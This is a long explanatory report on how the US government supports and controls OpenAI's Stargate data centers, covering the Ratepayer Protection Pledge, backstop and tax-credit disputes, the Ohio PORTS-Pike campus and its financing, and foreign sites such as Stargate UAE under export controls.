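On March 4, 2026, seven companies signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The companies made the promises, and the government gave them nothing in return, at least on paper.

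According to the American Public Power Association, the signatories agreed to build, bring or buy enough new power generation to meet their needs and to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require. MeriTalk adds that they would negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states and pay for the power and equipment set aside for them even if they don't use it.

Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls the pledge non-regulatory, so a household whose bill rises can't rely on it as it could on a rule. State regulators still decide how utilities divide their costs among customers. Crusoe, Vantage and SB Energy, which develop many of the Stargate sites, are not among the seven signatories.

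OpenAI gave up little by signing, because it had promised in January that its Stargate campuses would pay their own way. The pledge gave all seven companies a response to voters who blame data centers for their electricity bills. The Energy Department later cited it when announcing the Paducah and Savannah River projects, where the developers plan to generate more power than the data centers need.

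### The dispute over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources for help paying for chips. Asked what she meant, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". TheBlaze quotes her as saying that this would lower the cost of borrowing and increase the amount a company could borrow against its assets.

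A federal loan guarantee can let a borrower raise more money at a lower interest rate, because the government promises to repay the lenders if the borrower defaults. If a data center costs $10 billion and lenders cover 60 percent of it, roughly the share at Abilene, the owners must find $4 billion themselves. With a guarantee, lenders might cover 80 percent, and the owners would need only $2 billion. Taxpayers would spend nothing at first but could lose billions if OpenAI stopped paying.

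Friar withdrew the remark the same day. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. She said instead that American strength in technology required the private sector and government to play their part. Wheeler (2025) compares the two statements in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*. The second omits the guarantee but leaves room for other public support.

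The White House responded on November 6, when David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X, "There will be no federal bailout for AI," as The Edge Singapore reports. He reasoned that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that others would replace any that failed. He added that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier. The next day, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the administration was not considering a financial backstop for AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

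In a clarification hours after Sacks's post, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He added that governments should not pick winners or losers and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, according to Tom's Hardware.

Sacks's argument is persuasive about the technology, since several labs could supply what OpenAI supplies, but weaker about the financial damage. Oracle, SoftBank and the banks financing the Stargate sites have staked large sums on OpenAI's payments, and a new leader in AI would not necessarily rent OpenAI's old data centers or pay its debts. If OpenAI failed, the strongest pressure for a rescue might therefore come from its creditors, and a post on X would not bind a president or Congress facing that pressure.

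### The tax credit OpenAI had already requested

On November 7, Bloomberg reported on a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House nine days before Friar's interview. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the administration to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to AI data centers, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. The credit, part of the 2022 CHIPS Act, returns 35 percent of what companies invest in chip factories and in plants that make chipmaking equipment.

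If the credit applied to the whole estimated cost of Abilene, $31.2 billion, it would be worth almost $11 billion. For Stargate's full $500 billion, it would be worth $175 billion. By comparison, SiliconANGLE (2025) puts all the financing available under the CHIPS Act at $280 billion. Much of the credit would presumably go to owners such as Oracle and SoftBank and reach OpenAI through lower prices.

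Lehane argued that the wider credit would make capital cheaper, reduce the risk for early investors and ease bottlenecks. The letter also compared the 429 GW of power capacity China added in 2024 with the 51 GW added in the United States, and proposed a national target of 100 GW a year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) presented the request as support for an industrywide build-out, and nothing in the letter would limit the credit to OpenAI.

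The letter also asked for loan guarantees, but for manufacturers of products such as transformers, copper and electrical steel. Altman's denial was therefore accurate about guarantees for data centers, but he still wanted taxpayers to cover part of their cost. On the day Bloomberg's story appeared, he publicly repeated his request to expand the Chips Act tax credit, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI’s Altman urges U.S. to expand Chips Act tax credit*, which reproduces a Reuters report.

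Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, on November 18, 2025. She argued that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that officials would have to rescue it. She pointed to OpenAI's loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and asked whether the administration planned any explicit or implicit backstop.

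Warren overstated one point when she wrote that OpenAI wanted guarantees under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centers. In its letter, OpenAI had asked for the guarantees for suppliers. Her case on the tax credit was stronger. Congress created the credit to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States, and OpenAI's partners were already building in Texas without it. A credit for data centers would partly pay companies for work they were going to do anyway, though it might also get some sites built sooner.

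### What OpenAI has received since

Only Congress could widen the credit, and there is no sign that it has done so. OpenAI did get a guarantee for a data center in 2026, from Nvidia. According to *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, July 2026), Nvidia's backing would let SoftBank's energy subsidiary borrow on better terms for the Ohio campus, because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. Friar had described the same arrangement with the government as guarantor.

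Nvidia then cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 GW and that Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

In July 2026, the Energy Department finalized a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 transmission projects across Texas, according to *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026). The administration tied the loan to demand from data centers. Texas has three Stargate sites, and the new lines could help those that use the electricity grid, but they would equally help other companies' data centers nearby.

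### Industrial policy or sponsorship of one company

The written rules are strong evidence that this is industrial policy for a whole sector. The permitting order covers Google's and Meta's data centers on the same terms as OpenAI's, and the tariff exemption covers their chips. Amazon and xAI signed the same pledge. The developers chosen for Paducah and Savannah River have no announced tie to OpenAI. Sacks also said that other companies would replace a failed lab, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of sponsoring one of them.

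One reason to call federal support sponsorship is that Trump used the announcement to endorse one lab's data centers and promise to help them. Rules that apply equally to every company can also help some more than others. Easier permits for gas plants, for example, help OpenAI's partners most because they are building the most on-site power. A tax credit or guarantee open to everyone would similarly be worth more to OpenAI than to Google, which can borrow cheaply without help. But a policy can help the neediest company most without being designed for it, and the government has not granted OpenAI the two measures that would have helped it most.

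Officials' discretion is a better reason for suspicion. Under the July order, cabinet secretaries can designate projects that would not otherwise qualify, and the Commerce Department advises on who gets federal land. Gardizy and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick was involved in deciding which company would get government-controlled power in Ohio. OpenAI was among the most interested, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site.

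The companies all wanted the same electricity, so somebody had to choose among them, and choosing OpenAI would not in itself prove favoritism. Biden's order would have required an open competition with published criteria, including the effect on competition in AI. Trump's order has no such requirement for civilian land, which makes it difficult for a losing company or anyone else to tell whether the choice was fair.

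## The Ohio campus on federal land

PORTS-Pike, a data center campus planned for Pike County in southern Ohio, involves the federal government more closely than any other Stargate site does. The Department of Energy is leasing out some of the land, and the gas plants meant to power the campus depend on money that Japan pledged in a trade deal. OpenAI has agreed to rent about 8 GW of IT power there, more than the seven sites in Epoch AI's survey would have combined.

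### A former uranium plant

The campus takes its name from the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium for national defense during the Cold War. According to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the Atomic Energy Commission chose the location in 1952 for its power and water. Power is again the attraction, and SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing the campus, has told investors that the transmission lines there have capacity for a new customer partly because the old plant closed.

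The project came together in three announcements in 2026. On February 17, the US government announced a $33 billion, 9.2 GW gas plant near Portsmouth that SB Energy would operate, part of a trade deal with Japan, according to Enerdata's *The US and Japan agree on 9.2 GW gas-fired power project* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US's Largest* (2026) reports that it would be the largest gas plant in the United States, with about the capacity of nine traditional nuclear reactors.

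On March 20, the Energy and Commerce departments announced a partnership with SoftBank and the electric utility AEP Ohio to build a 10 GW data center at the old uranium plant. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended a groundbreaking in Piketon that day. OpenAI became the data center's first publicly named tenant when it announced its 20-year lease on August 17.

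Officials called PORTS-Pike a public–private partnership. The label fits this project better than the January 2025 White House announcement, because here the government is contributing land and expects to own part of the power supply.

### What each party contributes

| Party | Contribution | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Federal land | Landlord of part of the campus |
| Commerce Department and Japan | $33.3 billion of Japanese money for 9.2 GW of gas power | Expected joint owners of the gas plants |
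| AEP Ohio | $4.2 billion of power lines and substations, at SB Energy's expense | Utility |
| SB Energy | The data center buildings | Owner and operator |
| OpenAI | Rent for 20 years on about 8 GW of IT power | Tenant |
| Nvidia | $1.5 billion for SB Energy shares, and a guarantee of up to $105 billion | Exclusive chip supplier |

The federal share of the land may be small. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to the federal permitting council, places the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the government's site. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) lists 189 acres of the federal site for an initial phase. SB Energy has agreed to help pay for a faster cleanup of the old plant.

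OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, largely using AEP's existing equipment. The rest, due in phases through 2032, requires new power plants and transmission lines. OpenAI will pay rent only as finished capacity becomes available. It also has a financial interest in its landlord, SB Energy, which has given it warrants worth $5.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

Neither the $33.3 billion nor SB Energy's buildings include the chips. SB Energy's customers provide their own servers and semiconductors, according to Quartr's summary of its November prospectus (2026). Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that the first 4.25 GW would hold about 1.5 million of the company's chips. Each generation of chips would cost $150 billion to $200 billion, at least four times as much as the gas plants. OpenAI has said only that it will fund its commitments from its business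 and from investors. In July, Nvidia was reportedly considering a separate deal to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases (Axios, *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, 2026).

### Who chooses the Japanese investments

The money for the gas plants is part of a Japanese pledge to invest $550 billion in the United States by January 19, 2029, the day before Trump's term ends. The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* of September 4, 2025 lets the American president choose the investments from projects that an investment committee recommends. The Commerce Secretary chairs that committee, which first consults a second committee with members from both countries. After the president chooses a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to send the money.

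Japan can refuse to fund a project, but the United States would then take a larger share of later returns until the extra equaled the amount Japan had withheld. The president could also raise tariffs on Japanese goods, under a provision The Japan Times calls a "boomerang" clause.

The United States forms and manages a separate company for each investment. The two governments split the available cash equally until each has received a set amount, enough to repay Japan's money with interest over the life of the project or 20 years, whichever is shorter. After that, the United States takes 90 percent and Japan 10 percent.

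If Japan put $30 billion into a power plant at 5 percent interest, the set amount for the first year would be $3 billion, half repayment and half interest. If the plant had $7 billion to distribute, each government would get $3 billion, and the United States would get $900 million of the remaining $1 billion. Its total would be $3.9 billion, though it had put in no cash, and Japan's would be $3.1 billion. If the plant had only $4 billion to distribute, each would get $2 billion, and the unpaid $1 billion would carry over to later years.

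The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can end it by giving notice. But it lets the president decide where a very large sum of foreign money goes, with tariffs as a means of pressure. Private companies will still use most of what the money builds. The United States also intends, where feasible, to arrange federal land and faster permits for the projects Japan funds.

In Ohio, the Japanese money pays for power, not chips. Other projects under the deal also produce electricity, including gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania and small nuclear reactors in Tennessee and Alabama (Marshall and Camacho, 2026, *Details emerge about US-Japan deal's massive gas, nuclear AI projects*). But the memorandum lists artificial intelligence among the sectors it covers, so a president could select a data center or its chips for investment. The United States would then manage the company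 that held the investment.

The funding for the Ohio project is less settled than officials have implied. SB Energy told the permitting council that the Commerce Department had awarded money to the gas plants. But its prospectus says that "no binding or non-binding agreement has been executed" between the company and any government body on the plants' funding, construction, ownership or operation. The prospectus is more reliable because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors.

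The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* describes the gas plant as US government property. SB Energy, however, expects the Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state-owned lender, to jointly own the plants through a separate company, with a SoftBank affiliate running them.

### Why the published figures differ

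*Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026) describes a 10 GW data center with OpenAI as the customer for 8 GW of IT power. OpenAI appears to be renting the whole campus, since Nvidia (2026) explains that 10 GW of generation results in 8 GW of IT power. Cooling and other overhead presumably account for the remaining 2 GW. The ratio of 10 GW to 8 GW is 1.25, close to the 1.2 that Epoch AI uses for large cloud companies.

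The forecasts of construction jobs are harder to reconcile. In its March fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2026) forecast more than 10,000 jobs over four years. In August, OpenAI forecast 35,000 over six years. The longer schedule explains only a small part of the increase, since 10,000 jobs over four years would become 15,000 over six at the same rate. Neither organization explained its method. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) cautions that the higher figure does not mean 35,000 people working at the site at once.

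The $250 billion guarantee that Nvidia was discussing in July would have covered the entire campus, while the final $105 billion guarantee covers a little over half. The cap also fell from about $31 billion per gigawatt of IT power to about $25 billion. Nvidia has an option to cover the remaining 3.78 GW, which would bring its total to nearly $200 billion at the same rate.

Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent on the day reports of the July plan appeared, and the price of insuring its debt rose. When the company announced the smaller guarantee, its shares traded near a record high. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) argues that the earlier figure had made $105 billion look modest. As recently as the spring, Nvidia's maximum exposure on all such guarantees had been $3.5 billion.

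### Who pays if OpenAI leaves

SB Energy and its lenders bear the risk until a building is ready. OpenAI owes no rent before then, and it can terminate its leases under certain conditions if SB Energy misses construction milestones. Nvidia's guarantee covers only finished buildings.

Once a lease begins, OpenAI owes the rent. If OpenAI stops paying, or becomes insolvent and defaults, SB Energy must look first for another tenant at the same price and then for a buyer, according to The Next Web. If the proceeds fall short of a guaranteed minimum value for the lease, Nvidia pays the difference. For example, if the minimum for one building were $10 billion and a new lease brought in $6 billion, Nvidia would owe $4 billion. Nvidia's total payments for the first 4.25 GW cannot exceed $105 billion.

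Nvidia can also take over the lease, or postpone the decision for up to a year while paying certain project costs. Its guarantee on each lease lasts up to 20 years but ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating or terminates the lease as its terms allow.

OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays. State of AI points out that OpenAI would owe this money only after failing to pay its rent. The promise might still be useful if OpenAI missed payments for a few months and recovered, but it would be worth little in a bankruptcy.

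Nvidia argues that the site would keep its value without OpenAI because many other companies use Nvidia chips and could move in. Microsoft's decision to take over the planned expansion at Abilene partly supports this, but that expansion was 900 MW in a strong market, and PORTS-Pike is about ten times as large. In a slump, Nvidia might find no tenant for a site in rural Ohio. Its chip sales would probably be falling too, as Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) implies by noting that the guarantor's revenue depends on the tenant.

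At the 75 percent profit margin that Axios cites, one generation of chips for the first phase could earn Nvidia roughly $110 billion to $150 billion, more than it could lose on the guarantee. That profit would be less secure if Nvidia also lent OpenAI the money to buy the chips.

The second half of the campus has no guarantor yet. If Nvidia does not use its option, OpenAI must find another guarantor. SB Energy can terminate leases if the required credit support does not arrive on time. OpenAI's claim to the full 8 GW is therefore weaker than its claim to the first 4.25 GW.

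No federal agency guarantees any of the rent. If OpenAI left, the gas plants could lose their main customer, although they will also be able to sell power to the regional grid. Japan is supposed to provide the cash for the plants, so it would have the most to lose. The United States would lose its share of the returns.

### Cleared land and pending permits

After the groundbreaking in March, SB Energy wrote in the prospectus for its planned share listing that PORTS-Pike was not under construction, according to Latitude Media. Cape Fear Advisors reports that satellite images taken between October 27 and November 10 showed cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations.

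Unlike the other Stargate sites, PORTS-Pike is in FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates reviews by several agencies and publishes a schedule for them. The program does not waive any environmental laws. SB Energy applied to the Army Corps of Engineers on May 27 for a permit to build on the private land, and the permitting council accepted the project in June. Key reviews are scheduled to finish in late December 2026. They cover only about 1,300 acres and two buildings, although the full plan has up to 17.

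In July, Ohio's environmental agency found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species. By late October, SB Energy's plans before the agency included six data center buildings and a large gas plant, according to *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026).

The power supply is further behind. Portsmouth Gas DevCo has applied to the Ohio Power Siting Board to build a 1.77 GW gas plant, with hearings on December 10 and January 6. The plant would provide about a fifth of the planned 9.2 GW. As of mid-November, nobody had yet formally applied to build a second plant, of 5 GW, or filed for the gas pipeline. SB Energy has not explained how Portsmouth Gas DevCo is connected to the program Japan is supposed to fund.

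In November, SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to give up reservations for power equipment. SB Energy still says it has access to enough turbines to meet its schedule. AEP's roughly 50-mile transmission line has advanced further, with a settlement filed on November 3, but it still needs state approval and a study by PJM, the regional grid operator.

SB Energy also needs money. By October it was considering postponing its IPO to December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Nvidia has paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares and agreed to buy another $1.5 billion worth in the IPO, but that agreement lapses if the second purchase has not closed by May 15, 2027.

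The company had no final agreement with the county either. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms that would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings. Of that, $120 million would be due even if none of them operated.

The first 800 MW could arrive by the end of 2028 because it depends least on the new power plants, but the usual pace of construction leaves little room for delay. The other 90 percent of the campus depends on gas plants that still lack funding and permits. Federal officials have kept promoting the project. In October, Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh visited Cincinnati to publicize what could be the world's largest data center (Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

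### The government's rights over the compute

No published term gives the federal government a right to use, inspect or reassign the compute at PORTS-Pike. The closest thing to a right of use is a statement in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) that the data center "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. The department did not say how much computing time this would involve or which agency would receive it. OpenAI says it will use the capacity to train frontier models and serve demand for its products.

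The public has a clearer claim on the campus's electricity than on its computing power. SB Energy has committed to making spare generation and transmission capacity available to the grid, and the project is supposed to reduce its consumption or provide backup power in emergencies. A severe storm in Ohio could therefore interrupt some of OpenAI's work, but officials would not get to use the chips.

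OpenAI has promised to publish a yearly report on local hiring, community investment, water and energy. It has not offered officials access to the models it trains at the campus. Biden's order, since revoked, would have required companies leasing federal sites to provide that access.

Nvidia is the company with a published right to reassign the space. It can take over OpenAI's leases or have SB Energy find another tenant after a default. The Energy Department may also have some power as a landlord, but it did not announce the rent, length or conditions of its lease. Even if it could evict SB Energy, it would recover only the federal part of the campus and would have no automatic claim to the chips inside.

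A stake in the gas plants could also give the government leverage, because it would manage the company that owned them. Whether it could use the power supply to influence OpenAI would depend on contracts that SB Energy has not yet signed with any government body. The first gas plant is due to start operating in the third quarter of 2028.

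## Stargate projects outside the United States

American law controls the export of advanced AI chips, so the Commerce Department can decide who abroad may receive them. This gives the federal government a power over foreign Stargate projects that it lacks over those in Texas or Ohio. The largest foreign project, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), depends on the department's export decisions.

### OpenAI for Countries

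In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program for governments that wanted "their own Stargates" (OpenAI, 2025). It offers to help build data centers inside a partner country, where that country's data can stay, and to give citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services. OpenAI would also invest in a national start-up fund alongside local investors and keep improving the security of its models and the data centers that run them.

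The partner government shares the cost of its own data centers, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*. OpenAI also expects the government to invest in the wider Stargate program, most of which is in the United States. A country that accepted the whole offer would therefore help pay for American data centers too. The offer does not give the country a share in OpenAI's models or a say in which ones the company trains.

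OpenAI promises to run the program in coordination with the US government, but its announcement doesn't name an agency that must approve partners or describe a procedure for settling disagreements. Coordination matters most for projects that need a US export licence, because the government can block them by refusing it.

OpenAI's first goal was ten projects. By January 2026, eleven countries had signed up, according to RTÉ, but the deals differ greatly and some involve no data center. Estonia, for example, is introducing an educational version of ChatGPT in its secondary schools. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* describes further offerings in health, job skills, cybersecurity and disaster relief, led by George Osborne, a former British finance minister. Most of these cost far less than a gigawatt of chips, so the number of countries is a poor guide to how much compute OpenAI will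 have abroad.

### Stargate UAE

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, that would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. The plan was part of a new technology agreement between the two governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

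The following week, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1 GW cluster, a fifth of the planned campus, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. OpenAI thanked Trump for his support "in making it possible". He had a better claim to credit here than at Abilene, because the UAE needed his administration's permission to import the chips, whereas construction at Abilene began before he was elected.

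G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the Stargate UAE cluster through its data center company, Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking and security equipment, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. SoftBank is also a backer, though the partners did not announce how much it would contribute.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX, a fund that invests in OpenAI, and also controls G42, the company building OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site.

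The 1 GW cluster in the UAE will cost $30 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Oracle's Larry Ellison has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. OpenAI also hopes to serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

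The agreement also involves what OpenAI described as "dual investments", with the UAE putting money into Stargate's American sites as well as the Abu Dhabi cluster. In July 2026 the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Neither announcement gives an amount or identifies an American data center that the money has paid for.

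It is therefore hard to tell how much of this investment is new. MGX had joined the American venture four months before the two governments made their agreement, and Abu Dhabi's funds were already investing heavily in AI companies. As with the Japanese money for Ohio, the US government is steering an ally's capital toward AI infrastructure. Access to chips is a large part of what the UAE gets in return.

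### How export licences work

An export licence is permission to send a controlled product to a particular recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips. The exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, who will receive it and who will use it. BIS can approve the shipment, refuse it or attach conditions.

The rules still apply after the chips arrive, covering re-exports to another country and transfers between owners within the same country. For instance, a company in Abu Dhabi with a licence for 10,000 chips could not simply sell half of them to another local company.

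In Abu Dhabi, a change of tenant like the one at Abilene could require BIS's approval if the new company were not already cleared to receive the chips. American sites do not need this approval.

Exporters have needed licences to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East since October 2023, according to ThePrint. Officials feared China would use the region to get chips it could not buy directly, and they were particularly concerned about G42 because of its past ties to China. A later rule let data centers apply for approval themselves, so their suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment.

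The most powerful chips require a licence for export to any country, but BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in some of them. Norway and Britain can therefore receive the chips without a licence, although BIS could change its enforcement policy. BIS set out this approach on May 13, 2025, when it announced it was scrapping a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries. Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus two days later.

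### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026, the Commerce Department made it much easier to send AI chips to the UAE. Its rule lets UAE government agencies and approved companies receive the chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The approved companies include Amazon, Apple, xAI, G42 and G42's cloud business, Core42, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

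Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, even if the UAE government owns them. The exemption applies only if both the recipient and every end user are approved. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users remain in force.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. According to the Federal Register, the two must become American companies by that date or apply to keep their status. It is unclear what becoming American would mean for a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser.

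Under the rule, the US government gives up some control over individual shipments but still decides which companies are approved. BIS issued the rule without the usual public notice and comment period, which the law does not require for export controls, and BIS could tighten the rules again just as quickly. Data centers are especially exposed to such a change because their owners have to import new chips every few years to stay competitive.

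If the UAE government took over a data center full of exported chips, BIS could cut off replacements and punish the companies involved, but the existing chips might keep running for years.

Through export controls, the US government can decide who may have the chips and rule out some uses, which is part of the power it would have if it directed the computing itself. The 2025 agreement extends this control to people who rent computing time. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the campus's compute is reserved for American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest clouds) and approved cloud providers. No published term lets the US government choose which models OpenAI trains or runs there, or reassign OpenAI's machines to another lab.

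### Construction during a war

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was not yet running in late October 2026. In December 2025, the builders expected to finish it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By September, Khazna was promising it for the fourth quarter. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still said the opening was expected in 2026, without giving a specific date.

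A delay of one quarter is small for a project of this size, particularly during a war. If the 200 MW refers to IT power, the first phase will be about as large as two of the eight buildings at Abilene. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported in October 2025 that G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt in three years, or around late 2028.

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces warned in a video that Stargate UAE could be a target, and showed what they said was its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

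The UAE is now revising the plan for the rest of the campus, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The 5 GW would probably be spread across a network of data centers around the country instead of filling a single ten-square-mile site. Officials are considering air defenses and underground buildings, and may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. According to The Straits Times, the first phase is expected to continue with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review.

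Several smaller sites would be harder to destroy in one attack than one large campus, but less convenient for training, which would need very fast connections between the sites. Inference is easier to distribute because a single user's request needs relatively few chips. Dispersed sites would therefore suit the UAE's plan to offer AI services across the region better than a lab's plan to build one very large training cluster.

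A security company quoted in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, estimates that walls and blast-resistant panels would add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. For a $30 billion project, that would be at most about $2 billion. The company sells such products, and its estimate doesn't appear to cover missile interceptors or building inside a mountain.

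Analysts disagree about how much the attacks have hurt the Gulf's prospects. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran failed to scare off investors because the region's basic attractions have not changed. In March 2026, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reported a more mixed prediction that the UAE would remain active in AI but might have to look for sites abroad.

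The companies' behavior so far suggests that the war has made building in the Gulf more expensive but has not stopped it. Khazna says customer demand has not slowed. But Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Stargate UAE is less exposed to this risk than the other 4 GW of the campus because OpenAI and Oracle have already agreed to operate it.

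OpenAI has also made new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join its financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI's need for that money may make it harder to leave Abu Dhabi, even if the military risk grows.

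### Norway, Britain and other countries

The other foreign projects are smaller or less advanced. By September 2026, OpenAI had pulled back from other international Stargate sites and stopped using the name for newer projects, according to Fattah and colleagues. Even the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus reportedly no longer carried the name.

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 with the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. They planned 230 MW near Narvik, in the far north, and possibly another 290 MW later. The site was supposed to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. RTÉ reported in January that OpenAI was to be the site's first customer. Microsoft reportedly took over capacity intended for OpenAI that spring, much as it did at Abilene.

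Stargate UK, announced in September 2025 with Nscale and Nvidia, was much smaller. It was to start with up to 8,000 chips and could grow to 31,000, fewer than the 50,000 or so in one building at Abilene. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation, and said it would proceed when conditions were right. Neither the British nor the Norwegian project faced the licensing hurdle that the Abu Dhabi project did, so easy access to American chips was not enough to keep OpenAI committed.

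In South Korea, OpenAI's partners are the industrial groups Samsung and SK, which make most of the world's advanced memory chips. In October 2025 they signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate and agreed to explore data centers in the country, starting at about 20 MW. The supply agreement probably matters more to OpenAI than data centers of that size. No South Korean Stargate site is known to be operating.

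In India, OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to become the first customer of a data center business owned by Tata Consultancy Services. The plan starts at 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW. OpenAI is not known to be using any of that capacity yet.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data center in Patagonia, Argentina, of up to 500 MW, costing up to $25 billion. By May 2026 the project had made no further progress, and Argentina's Economy Ministry had received no formal application to its incentive program for large investments. Neither company is known to have announced a withdrawal.

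### Whether chips abroad are secure

OpenAI justifies building abroad by arguing that other countries will adopt someone's AI, and that it would be better for them to adopt America's. Chris Lehane told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Maginative. A country that builds its schools and public services around American models and chips would find it costly to switch to Chinese ones.

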